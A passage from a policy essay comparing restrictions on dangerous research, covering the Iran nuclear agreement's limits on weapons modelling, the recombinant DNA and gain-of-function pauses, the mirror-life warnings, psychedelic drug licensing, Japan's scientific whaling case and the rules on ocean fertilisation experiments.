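| Tests of linked centrifuges | Link up to 10 IR-4s; begin testing up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s after eight and a half years | 10 years |
| Computer modelling of new centrifuges | Continue, including at universities, but seek approval before testing a prototype | 10 years for the approval rule |
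| Reprocessing spent fuel | No research, though Iran could still extract isotopes for medicine and industry | 15 years |
| Plutonium and uranium metal | No research, except that Iran could seek approval for small-scale work on reactor fuel after 10 years | 15 years |
| Computer modelling of nuclear explosives | None | No end date |

Iran also had to conduct its enrichment research without accumulating enriched uranium. In tests of linked IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, welded pipes recombined the enriched and depleted gas. Engineers could measure how well the centrifuges worked, but nobody could collect enriched uranium from them. Inspectors could check the welds and count the centrifuges, so they did not have to monitor what the engineers learned.

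The agreement protected some research as well as restricting it. Foreign partners would help Iran rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak for research and medical isotopes, using a design that produced little plutonium. Iran would turn its underground enrichment plant at Fordow into a physics centre. Foreign laboratories would also carry out tests that required cutting open Iran's reactor fuel, so that Iranian specialists could get the results without building facilities that could extract plutonium.

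### Section T and the problem of computer models

Section T of the annex dealt with designing the bomb. Its first item, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The section also barred explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction. Some systems for setting off explosives at many points at once, and some high-speed cameras for studying explosions, also have non-nuclear uses, so Iran could work on them, but only with the Joint Commission's approval.

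The negotiators had good reason to include this work. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* reports the IAEA's finding that Iran modelled implosion and nuclear yield until 2009, but American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003. Even organisations that had studied Iran for years thus differed by about six years on when such work stopped.

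Equipment is easier to find than software. An inspector can recognise a high-speed camera or a chamber for testing explosives, although some relevant equipment also has civilian uses, such as the multipoint detonation systems in oil exploration laboratories. A weapons simulation can run on ordinary computers, which a university might also be using lawfully to model centrifuges. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, the agreement's procedure for settling the dispute could take up to 24 days, which is ample time to delete files but usually too short to remove all traces of uranium from a building.

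In September 2017 the IAEA's director-general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that his agency's tools for checking Section T were limited and that clarification would help. Opponents of the agreement took this as evidence that nobody was enforcing it. In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) replied that the agency thought it could fulfil 90 to 95 per cent of its Section T duties with its existing powers and could demand access to any site if it had questions. That figure is a rough estimate of how much of the work the agency had the legal powers to do, not of the share of secret simulations inspectors would have caught.

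The IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past weapons work and the parties to agree on detailed specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc opposed a list of specifications because it might allow Iran to work just below the thresholds. He preferred to investigate suspicious cases one by one. His approach is sensible for equipment, but it depends on somebody noticing a case. With computer models, the first clue would probably have to come from a spy or a defector.

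Blanc also wrote that nobody had made a credible charge that Iran was breaking Section T, and that the American government would have publicised any evidence of it. The Institute for Science and International Security later alleged that Iran had probably carried out prohibited modelling after 2016, but acknowledged that cover stories for such work are often hard to see through. That difficulty makes the allegation hard to confirm, and it also means that the earlier lack of evidence was only weak evidence of compliance.

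### Compliance and collapse

Iran largely kept to the limits that inspectors could measure. It slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected the excess both times. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) found that Iran was still complying almost a year later.

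Iran then began to abandon the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. In early 2021 it made a few grams of uranium metal and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and by April it was enriching to 60 per cent. Shipping uranium abroad and dismantling machines might still reverse much of this, but Iranian engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

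By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA. That would be enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing more than ten nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The attacks destroyed many centrifuges, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium.

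In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) to bring back the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it needed no vote. This solved Baruch's problem without abolishing the veto. The sanctions returned in late September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move unlawful. On 18 October, the resolution's original end date, all three declared that it had expired.

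### What made research bans possible

Iraq accepted a sweeping ban because it had lost a war and needed the ceasefire. The victors of the Second World War did something similar in Japan, where American troops destroyed the country's cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator, in November 1945. A defeated government has little power to bargain on behalf of its physicists, and the countries imposing the ban don't have to obey it.

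Iran had not lost a war, and it obtained far better terms. Sanctions had damaged its economy, so the other parties could offer relief from them, but they still had to let centrifuge research continue and agree that most of the limits would expire. The restrictions applied to Iran alone, and the Security Council stated in the resolution that they should not set a precedent for other states. Governments with their own nuclear programmes could therefore support limits on Iranian research that they would probably have refused for themselves.

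In 1946 the United States proposed a research ban for every country, and a great power with its own bomb programme refused it. As Gsponer and colleagues noted, the Pelindaba Treaty bans research on nuclear explosives across a continent, and it was not imposed on a defeated country or aimed at a single one. But South Africa had dismantled its bombs before African states signed the treaty in 1996, and no other African state was known to be close to building one.

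## Risky biological experiments: when the research itself is the danger

Scientists and national funding agencies, rather than treaties, have set most of the limits on biological experiments that are dangerous in themselves. A rule based on the purpose of research, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, can't restrict these experiments. A virologist who makes an influenza virus spread more easily in order to design a vaccine has a peaceful purpose, but the virus would be just as infectious if it escaped. Some people argue that training a very capable AI model is hazardous in the same way. Restricting such work requires defining the experiments themselves, which biologists have been trying to do since 1974.

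### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

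In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. Berg and his colleagues could not enforce the pause, but no one is known to have broken it.

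About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and large-scale work that might make harmful products.

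The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions it funded, although companies generally followed them too. NIH began to relax them in 1978, as no illnesses came to light and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe. By 1982 it had exempted most experiments and replaced its outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. That year, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

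Genetic engineering research continued after Asilomar, though some studies of tumour viruses were delayed for years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. The lack of accidents does not settle whether he was right, since the precautions may have prevented some. But the rules were easy to loosen as evidence came in, because the funding agency could revise them without renegotiating a treaty.

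The pause did not deter the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, whose staff later engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the types of experiment Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do.

The guidelines remain in force in revised form. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research.

### The influenza pauses of 2012 and 2014

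The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the viruses might escape, or that someone might copy the work. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

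In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and on work with the viruses that already did. They continued to study strains found in nature. They extended the pause until January 2013, when they judged that several governments had set adequate conditions for the work.

The two teams published their results during the pause. An American advisory board first asked them to leave out important details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing, much as it would for dual-use equipment. The pause therefore limited experiments for a year but did not keep the knowledge secret.

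The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. It withheld new funding from projects reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It could still fund tests of natural strains unless the tests were likely to strengthen the virus.

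The pause halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS work shows why exemptions were necessary. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines needed a version of the virus adapted to mice. That version would be more harmful to a mammal, so the pause covered it, but nobody had much reason to think it would be more dangerous to people.

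The funding pause ended in December 2017, when a new framework required federal health officials to review proposed research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The framework excluded disease surveillance and vaccine development.

These rules still depended on the funding agency to recognise a risky project. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an internal NIH committee considered work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in mid-2016. The organisation, which campaigns on the issue, says committee members relied on assumptions instead of checking more deeply. Its account is partisan, but it points to a real weakness in the rules, which let the agency that wanted the science done decide whether the pause applied to it.

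### The American ban on funding

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his officials wrote a new policy. The order came one day before a policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. NIH gave the institutions it funded until 30 June to identify such work, according to the University of Maine's research compliance page.

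The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy in July 2026, more than a year after the order. The policy lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing the species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes is ineligible for federal money if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

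Research that only has the potential to produce a dangerous result may receive money after an independent board reviews it and recommends funding. The board must ensure that the project would not become prohibited research. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years for failing to recognise or report it.

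Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the seven outcomes to a 2004 American report, which proposed them as reasons to review an experiment. A 2012 policy also used seven such effects to trigger review, but only for 15 agents and toxins. The 2026 policy drops the list of agents and prohibits the most serious cases instead of requiring review.

The ban applies only to federal funding, so a company that takes no federal money may still do the experiments, although the government encourages it to adopt equivalent controls. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind each year. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

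The American policy also allows purely computational work, including using software to design a new organism, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, the restriction begins when somebody proposes to make the organism. The nuclear agreement with Iran, by contrast, banned computer models of nuclear explosives. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of withholding funds from it.

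Compliance depends mainly on signed statements, in which scientists must attest whether their projects fall under the policy. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements claiming that a project falls outside the policy. An auditor can compare a statement with the research plan, but may not be able to tell from the plan what the experiment will produce.

### Complaints about the definitions

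NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a *Science* news report (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few specialists consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that projects NIH had flagged would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements, due in November.

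The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between prohibited and merely potential research ambiguous and warned that the policy would hinder work on infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that scientists do experiments because they can't predict the results.

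Some supporters of tighter control were also dissatisfied. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter rules, said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, replied that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research brings great benefits and that the policy reserves the closest scrutiny for work with extraordinary risks (quoted in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*). He also defended the independent board, saying that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, welcomed case-by-case review of borderline research because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

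The policy partly meets the critics' objections. Under its text, an outcome that experts consider possible but highly unlikely does not count as a potential one. The requirement of serious harm to society should also spare much tuberculosis research. But almost nothing else narrows the definition, because the seven outcomes apply to any agent that can cause disease. A university that risks losing five years of funding has a strong reason to drop a borderline project rather than argue that its consequences would be minor. Gronvall's objection is therefore the most serious. The board can help with foreseeable risks, but it cannot tell a scientist in advance what an experiment will show.

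### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had hoped to.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across many species. They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international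 experts*.

Their request covered only one kind of product, so chemists could continue to make individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and might become long-lasting drugs. The scientists also wanted more research on how these molecules interact with the immune system, so that others could test the warning.

Several members of the group were giving up their own ambitions. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, supported caution but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

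Scientists have since discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the news site KZ24 (2026), reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that it could have catastrophic consequences in some scenarios. British government advisers were less certain, because the reversed structure that helps a mirror bacterium evade immunity might also make it worse at infecting cells.

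The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which it covers in a footnote to its list. No government had passed a law against the research by September, according to Huxiu's translation, and some scientists thought a ban was premature. In October, the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules that would include screening orders for synthetic DNA but still allow useful mirror molecules.

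RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy in July to prevent the creation of mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that governments must act before the first organism exists because containment may be impossible afterwards. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. The American funding policy makes such cooperation harder because it bars federal support for life-science research in countries of concern.

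Scientists were still refraining from trying to create mirror bacteria in May 2026, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The article attributes this restraint to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money was at stake, the community was small, no state had committed to building one first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. These reasons are plausible, but one case cannot show that all five were necessary. The restraint also hasn't really been tested, because nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium. It will become harder to maintain as chemists make more of the parts, some of which would also be useful for drugs.

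### Narrow definitions and lost research

| Restraint | What it covered | Work stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Those experiments, as far as anyone knows | About 7 months, then partly replaced by containment rules |
| Influenza researchers' pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible among mammals, and work with the resulting viruses | Experiments in a small number of laboratories | 1 year |
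| American funding pause, 2014 | Strengthening influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | About 3 years |
| American order and policy, 2025 and 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent | 40 projects in 2025 and at least a few more later | Since May 2025 |
| Mirror-life warning, 2024 | Creating mirror organisms | Work aimed at a mirror cell | Since December 2024 |

The two American funding restrictions suggest that a broader definition stops more research, although even 40 projects are a tiny share of what NIH funds. The recombinant DNA letter may have delayed more science than either restriction, because it applied to a new method that laboratories in many countries wanted to use.

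How easily scientists can recognise the forbidden work matters as much as how broad the ban is. A virologist often can't know whether a change will make a virus more transmissible until somebody has tested it, so a rule against that outcome also discourages experiments that would have turned out harmless. A ban on making living mirror cells is clearer, because a chemist knows whether a project is meant to produce one. But a ban that applied only to the finished organism would come too late. An enforceable ban would have to prohibit some earlier step, and would then start to restrict the chemistry that the 38 scientists wanted to protect.

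## Drugs, whaling and ocean fertilisation: how research exemptions work in practice

The civilian rules on mind-altering drugs, whaling and dumping at sea depend on research exemptions much more heavily than weapons treaties usually do. Their exemptions also have a longer and fuller record of what happens when officials decide which projects count as research. Scientists almost stopped studying psychedelics even though the drug treaty allowed them to continue. Japan killed more than 10,000 whales in the Antarctic under the whaling treaty's exemption. Governments that oversee ocean experiments have tried to avoid both outcomes by assessing each proposal separately.

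### What the drug convention allows

The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances divides drugs such as LSD and amphetamines among four schedules. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a drug's potential for dependence and abuse, and its usefulness in medicine. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose members are governments, then chooses a schedule. It must accept the WHO's medical and scientific findings but may also weigh economic, social and legal factors. LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, are in Schedule I, which has the strictest rules.

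The parties to the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* did not set out to stop research. In the preamble, they recognise that medical and scientific use of these substances is "indispensable" and that availability for it "should not be unduly restricted" (Centre for International Law, 1971).

Article 7 requires each government to prohibit all use of Schedule I drugs except for scientific and very limited medical purposes. Only authorised people may use the drugs, and only in institutions that the government controls or has specifically approved. Anyone who makes, trades or possesses them needs a special licence or prior authorisation. The treaty lets governments allow drugs in the other schedules, but not Schedule I, to be used in some industrial processes and to capture wild animals.

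An earlier draft would have required scientists to give notice of every animal or laboratory study and get permission for any other project. The negotiators dropped this, so the final treaty controls people and places more than individual experiments. But Article 23 lets governments adopt stricter rules, and many did.

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to test psilocybin on patients with depression. The hospital needs a licence to hold the drug. A licensed manufacturer has to make it, and if that manufacturer is abroad, both governments must authorise the shipment. As with any drug trial, the psychiatrist also needs approval from an ethics committee and a medicines regulator. Each step may be reasonable, but a delay at any of them holds up the whole trial.

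### Why psychedelic research nearly stopped

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists published more than a thousand clinical papers on LSD and similar drugs, covering about 40,000 patients. This work had almost stopped by the end of the 1970s.

In a 2013 article, David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors Leslie King and David Nichols argued that national and international drug controls had made research on psychedelics, cannabis and MDMA (ecstasy) difficult and often almost impossible. They cited the collapse in clinical studies and the burden of licensing. For years, British hospitals could stock heroin as a painkiller without the special licence they needed for psilocybin. Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, added that the controls had also failed at their main task of stopping recreational use, which he called a "vain hope".

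Officials put a drug in the strictest legal class partly because it has no accepted medical use, and that classification makes it harder to find one.

In a review of Nutt's memoir, Hilton (2022) describes how Nutt struggled to get ethics approval for a study of psilocybin and depression, and then to obtain the drug. Only the difficulty in obtaining the drug follows directly from the drug laws, since any clinical trial needs ethics approval. Nutt was also involved in the political dispute, because the British government had dismissed him as chair of its drugs advisory council in 2009.

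The timing suggests that the treaty did not cause the original collapse. It did not enter into force until 1976, and the United States joined only in 1980 and Britain in 1986. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, had stopped supplying it to researchers in the mid-1960s. National laws are more plausible causes, especially the American Controlled Substances Act of 1970, but they also came after the decline had begun.

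Stricter rules for clinical trials probably caused some of the decline in psychedelic research. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove in controlled studies that their products worked. The historian Matthew Oram has argued that LSD therapy fitted these rules badly. Its results depended on the therapist and the setting, and patients could easily tell whether they had received LSD or a placebo. Funding also ran out, and companies had little reason to pay for trials of a drug whose patent had expired. Recreational use and reports of secret CIA experiments damaged the field's reputation. *Medicine 4.0*, a 2026 opinion article, lists regulation, funding, stigma, politics and commercial incentives among the reasons why fields lie dormant, although it treats the 1970 law as the turning point for psychedelics.

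Putting a drug in the most restrictive class can deter research that the law permits. Universities may conclude that studying the drug would damage their reputations, and funders may conclude that the work will never lead to a medicine.

The revival is a partial test, because it happened while psilocybin and LSD remained in Schedule I. American researchers resumed small human studies in the 1990s, and a 2006 study of psilocybin at Johns Hopkins University attracted wide attention. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health awarded its first grant in about fifty years to test a psychedelic of this kind as a treatment. Australia let psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA for certain conditions from July 2023. American regulators rejected MDMA therapy in 2024, partly because most trial participants could guess whether they had taken the drug. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported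 that a single dose of synthetic psilocybin had reduced depression more than a placebo in a large late-stage trial.

Article 7 therefore allows research when regulators are willing and somebody will pay. But the revival has mostly involved a few famous drugs with wealthy backers. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, published in June 2026, describes the position of newer drugs. Laboratories and police have detected more than 1,400 of them since 2009. Governments often put them in the strictest national class, sometimes without formally assessing the risks. This classification may prevent scientists from finding out how dangerous the drugs are.

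The treaty text was probably a minor cause of the lost decades of research, and national licensing a larger one. The drafters' mistake was to say in the preamble that research should remain possible but give scientists no way to enforce this, so a government could refuse every licence application and still comply with the treaty.

### Japan's special permits for whaling

The 1946 whaling convention has the opposite weakness. Under Article VIII, any government may give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". The convention's other rules do not apply to these whales, and the permit holder may sell the meat. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee comments on a proposed permit but cannot refuse it.

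Few governments had a strong reason to misuse this clause while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, which exempted it from the decision, but withdrew the objection in 1986. The following season it began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales, according to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment.

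In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with a larger programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the first. The new programme had no end date and aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in the structure of whale populations and improve the management of minke whales.

| Species | Planned catch each year | Actual catch |
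|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, give or take 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

Australia took Japan to the Court in 2010. It argued that scientific research under the convention must have defined and achievable objectives relevant to conserving whales, use appropriate methods, undergo peer review, and not harm whale populations. Killing whales would be an appropriate method only if no other method could answer the research question. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* explains that Australia and others had already shown how much scientists could learn from satellite tags, small skin samples, photographs and underwater sound. Japan replied that the exemption covered JARPA II, so the limits on commercial whaling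 did not apply.

### The test the Court applied

The Court rejected Australia's four criteria, which it thought described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words. It also declined to write its own definition. But it held that a government's opinion could not settle whether its whaling was for science, and it set a two-part test. The programme must involve scientific research, and if it kills whales, its design and implementation must be reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

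The second part let the judges examine JARPA II without ruling on whether its research was important or well conceived. They looked at the reasons for killing whales, the number killed, how Japan chose its sample sizes, and how the actual catch compared with the plan. They also considered the timetable, the published results and cooperation with other researchers. The private motives of officials did not matter, and selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme, but a government could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed.

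JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. The Court accepted that scientists could not get some of the data without killing whales, but found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer by using other methods. The planned catch of 850 minke whales a year was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes overlapped considerably. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give the information it wanted. Japan also kept its targets unchanged for years while catching far fewer whales, and said that the smaller catches could still give meaningful results, which made the minke target hard to justify.

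JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Neither addressed the programme's objectives, and both used whales from its early feasibility study.

In March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) pointed out that the Court did not rule on whether whaling itself is lawful. A commentary from Lancaster University (2014) welcomed the result but said the judges could have explained more about how to interpret the convention.

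Japan's best argument was that the phrase "thinks fit" appears to leave the decision to each government, but the phrase applies to the number of whales and the conditions of a permit. If it also let a government decide what counts as research, the clause's requirement of a scientific purpose would have no effect, and any whaling nation could escape the ban by describing its hunting as research. The Court's reading is therefore better, and it is also practical because outsiders can compare a programme with its stated aims.

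### What Japan did after the judgment

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about research on marine life from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Two months later its ships returned to the Antarctic under a new programme, although an expert panel of the Whaling Commission had said that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. The programme set a target of 333 minke whales a year and included more non-lethal work.

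The new target was about 60 per cent below the old one but more than three times the actual catch in 2012–13. A government may therefore be able to pass the Court's test by writing a more modest plan and carrying it out.

In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. Since July 2019 it has hunted whales commercially in its own waters and has stopped hunting them in the Antarctic. The judgment helped to end the use of the exemption for large catches, but it came more than 26 years after Japan first used the exemption. One result was that the treaty lost its most important whaling member.

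### Ocean fertilisation and the 2008 resolution

Adding iron to parts of the ocean makes microscopic plants called phytoplankton grow. They take up carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon may sink to the deep sea when they die. By 2007, scientists had tested this in about a dozen small experiments, and several private companies were planning to add large quantities of iron. Dotto and Pelkey (2015), in *Assessing Scientific Legitimacy*, trace the international rules to the bad publicity that followed.

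Two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, offered a way to regulate ocean fertilisation. Under both, placing material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping unless it is contrary to the treaty's aims. In 2008 the parties resolved that they should not allow ocean fertilisation except for "legitimate scientific research". The briefing *Ocean Fertilization* (2010) points out that they had not yet agreed what that meant, though they later did.

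The gap soon led to a dispute. In January 2009 the German government halted LOHAFEX, a German-Indian iron fertilisation experiment, while the ship was on its way, because environmental groups said the experiment broke international rules. After several scientific reviews, the government let it proceed. The scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic and found that little extra carbon sank.

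### The 2010 assessment framework

The parties supplied the missing test in October 2010. *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization*, published by the UN's International Maritime Organization, sets out how a government should judge each proposal.

The first step is an initial assessment with four criteria. Scientists must design the experiment to add to scientific knowledge and explain why other methods could not reasonably achieve the same result. Economic interests should not influence the work, and nobody should make money directly from the experiment or its outcomes, although researchers may pay for services and later profit from a patent. Other scientists must review the proposal. The team must commit to publishing its results in peer-reviewed journals and plan to release its data by a set time. A proposal that fails any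 of these criteria must be revised before it can continue.

Australia later failed to persuade the Court to read some similar criteria into the whaling convention. The parties to the dumping treaties wrote theirs down in advance, so a reviewer does not have to infer them from the words "scientific research". The parties also ruled out most direct profit, whereas the whaling convention allowed the sale of meat.

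A proposal that passes then goes through an environmental assessment. The team states how much material it will add, where, and what it expects to happen. It describes the site, including currents and protected species, and predicts where the material will travel. It then estimates how severe and how likely each possible harm is, such as toxic algae, loss of oxygen in deep water, or a shortage of nutrients for marine life downstream, and says how uncertain those estimates are. It also plans how to monitor the experiment and when to stop it.

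The government decides only after that. It should consult those affected and seek consent from every country with jurisdiction over the area or in the region that the experiment might affect. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptable, it must reject the proposal or ask for changes. An approval applies to a defined area and period, and the documents become public. Afterwards the team reports what happened, and the government can change or revoke the approval based on the results.

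IMO's *Assessment Framework* states that every experiment, whatever its size, should go through the entire process, though a small one may need less information, and that governments should not create their own exemptions. This prevents a company from splitting a large project into many small ones to avoid assessment. But a team with a few barrels of iron also faces much of the procedure designed for a large experiment, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts small laboratories from international declarations.

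Scientists ran no more iron experiments in the open ocean for at least fifteen years after LOHAFEX. The framework may have discouraged some, but the disappointing result, the cost of research ships and public opposition may explain the gap equally well. The causes are hard to separate, as with psychedelics.

### An amendment that is not in force

The 2008 and 2010 resolutions are not legally binding. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The plan to profit from the credits would have counted against the project in the initial assessment, but no government had assessed it.

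In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules legally binding and let them cover other kinds of marine geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interventions in the ocean, such as those meant to counteract climate change). Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and governments could permit it only as legitimate scientific research.

Britain was the first state to accept the amendment, according to IMO. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists eight others that had accepted it by 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Two-thirds of the parties must accept an amendment to the Protocol, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*. The Protocol has more than fifty parties, so this amendment has perhaps a quarter of the support it needs. The United States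 belongs to the older Convention but not to the Protocol, so the amendment would not bind it.

### The 2010 decision on geoengineering

Two weeks after the parties adopted the ocean framework, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan, and agreed to a much broader restriction. C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* reports that more than 190 nations took part. They decided that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and governments have properly considered the risks.

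The decision exempts small-scale scientific studies in a "controlled setting", if scientists need to gather specific data and have first assessed the possible environmental effects. It does not define how small a study must be or what makes a setting controlled. A sealed tank of seawater clearly qualifies, but even a tiny patch of open ocean may not, and neither may an experiment in the atmosphere.

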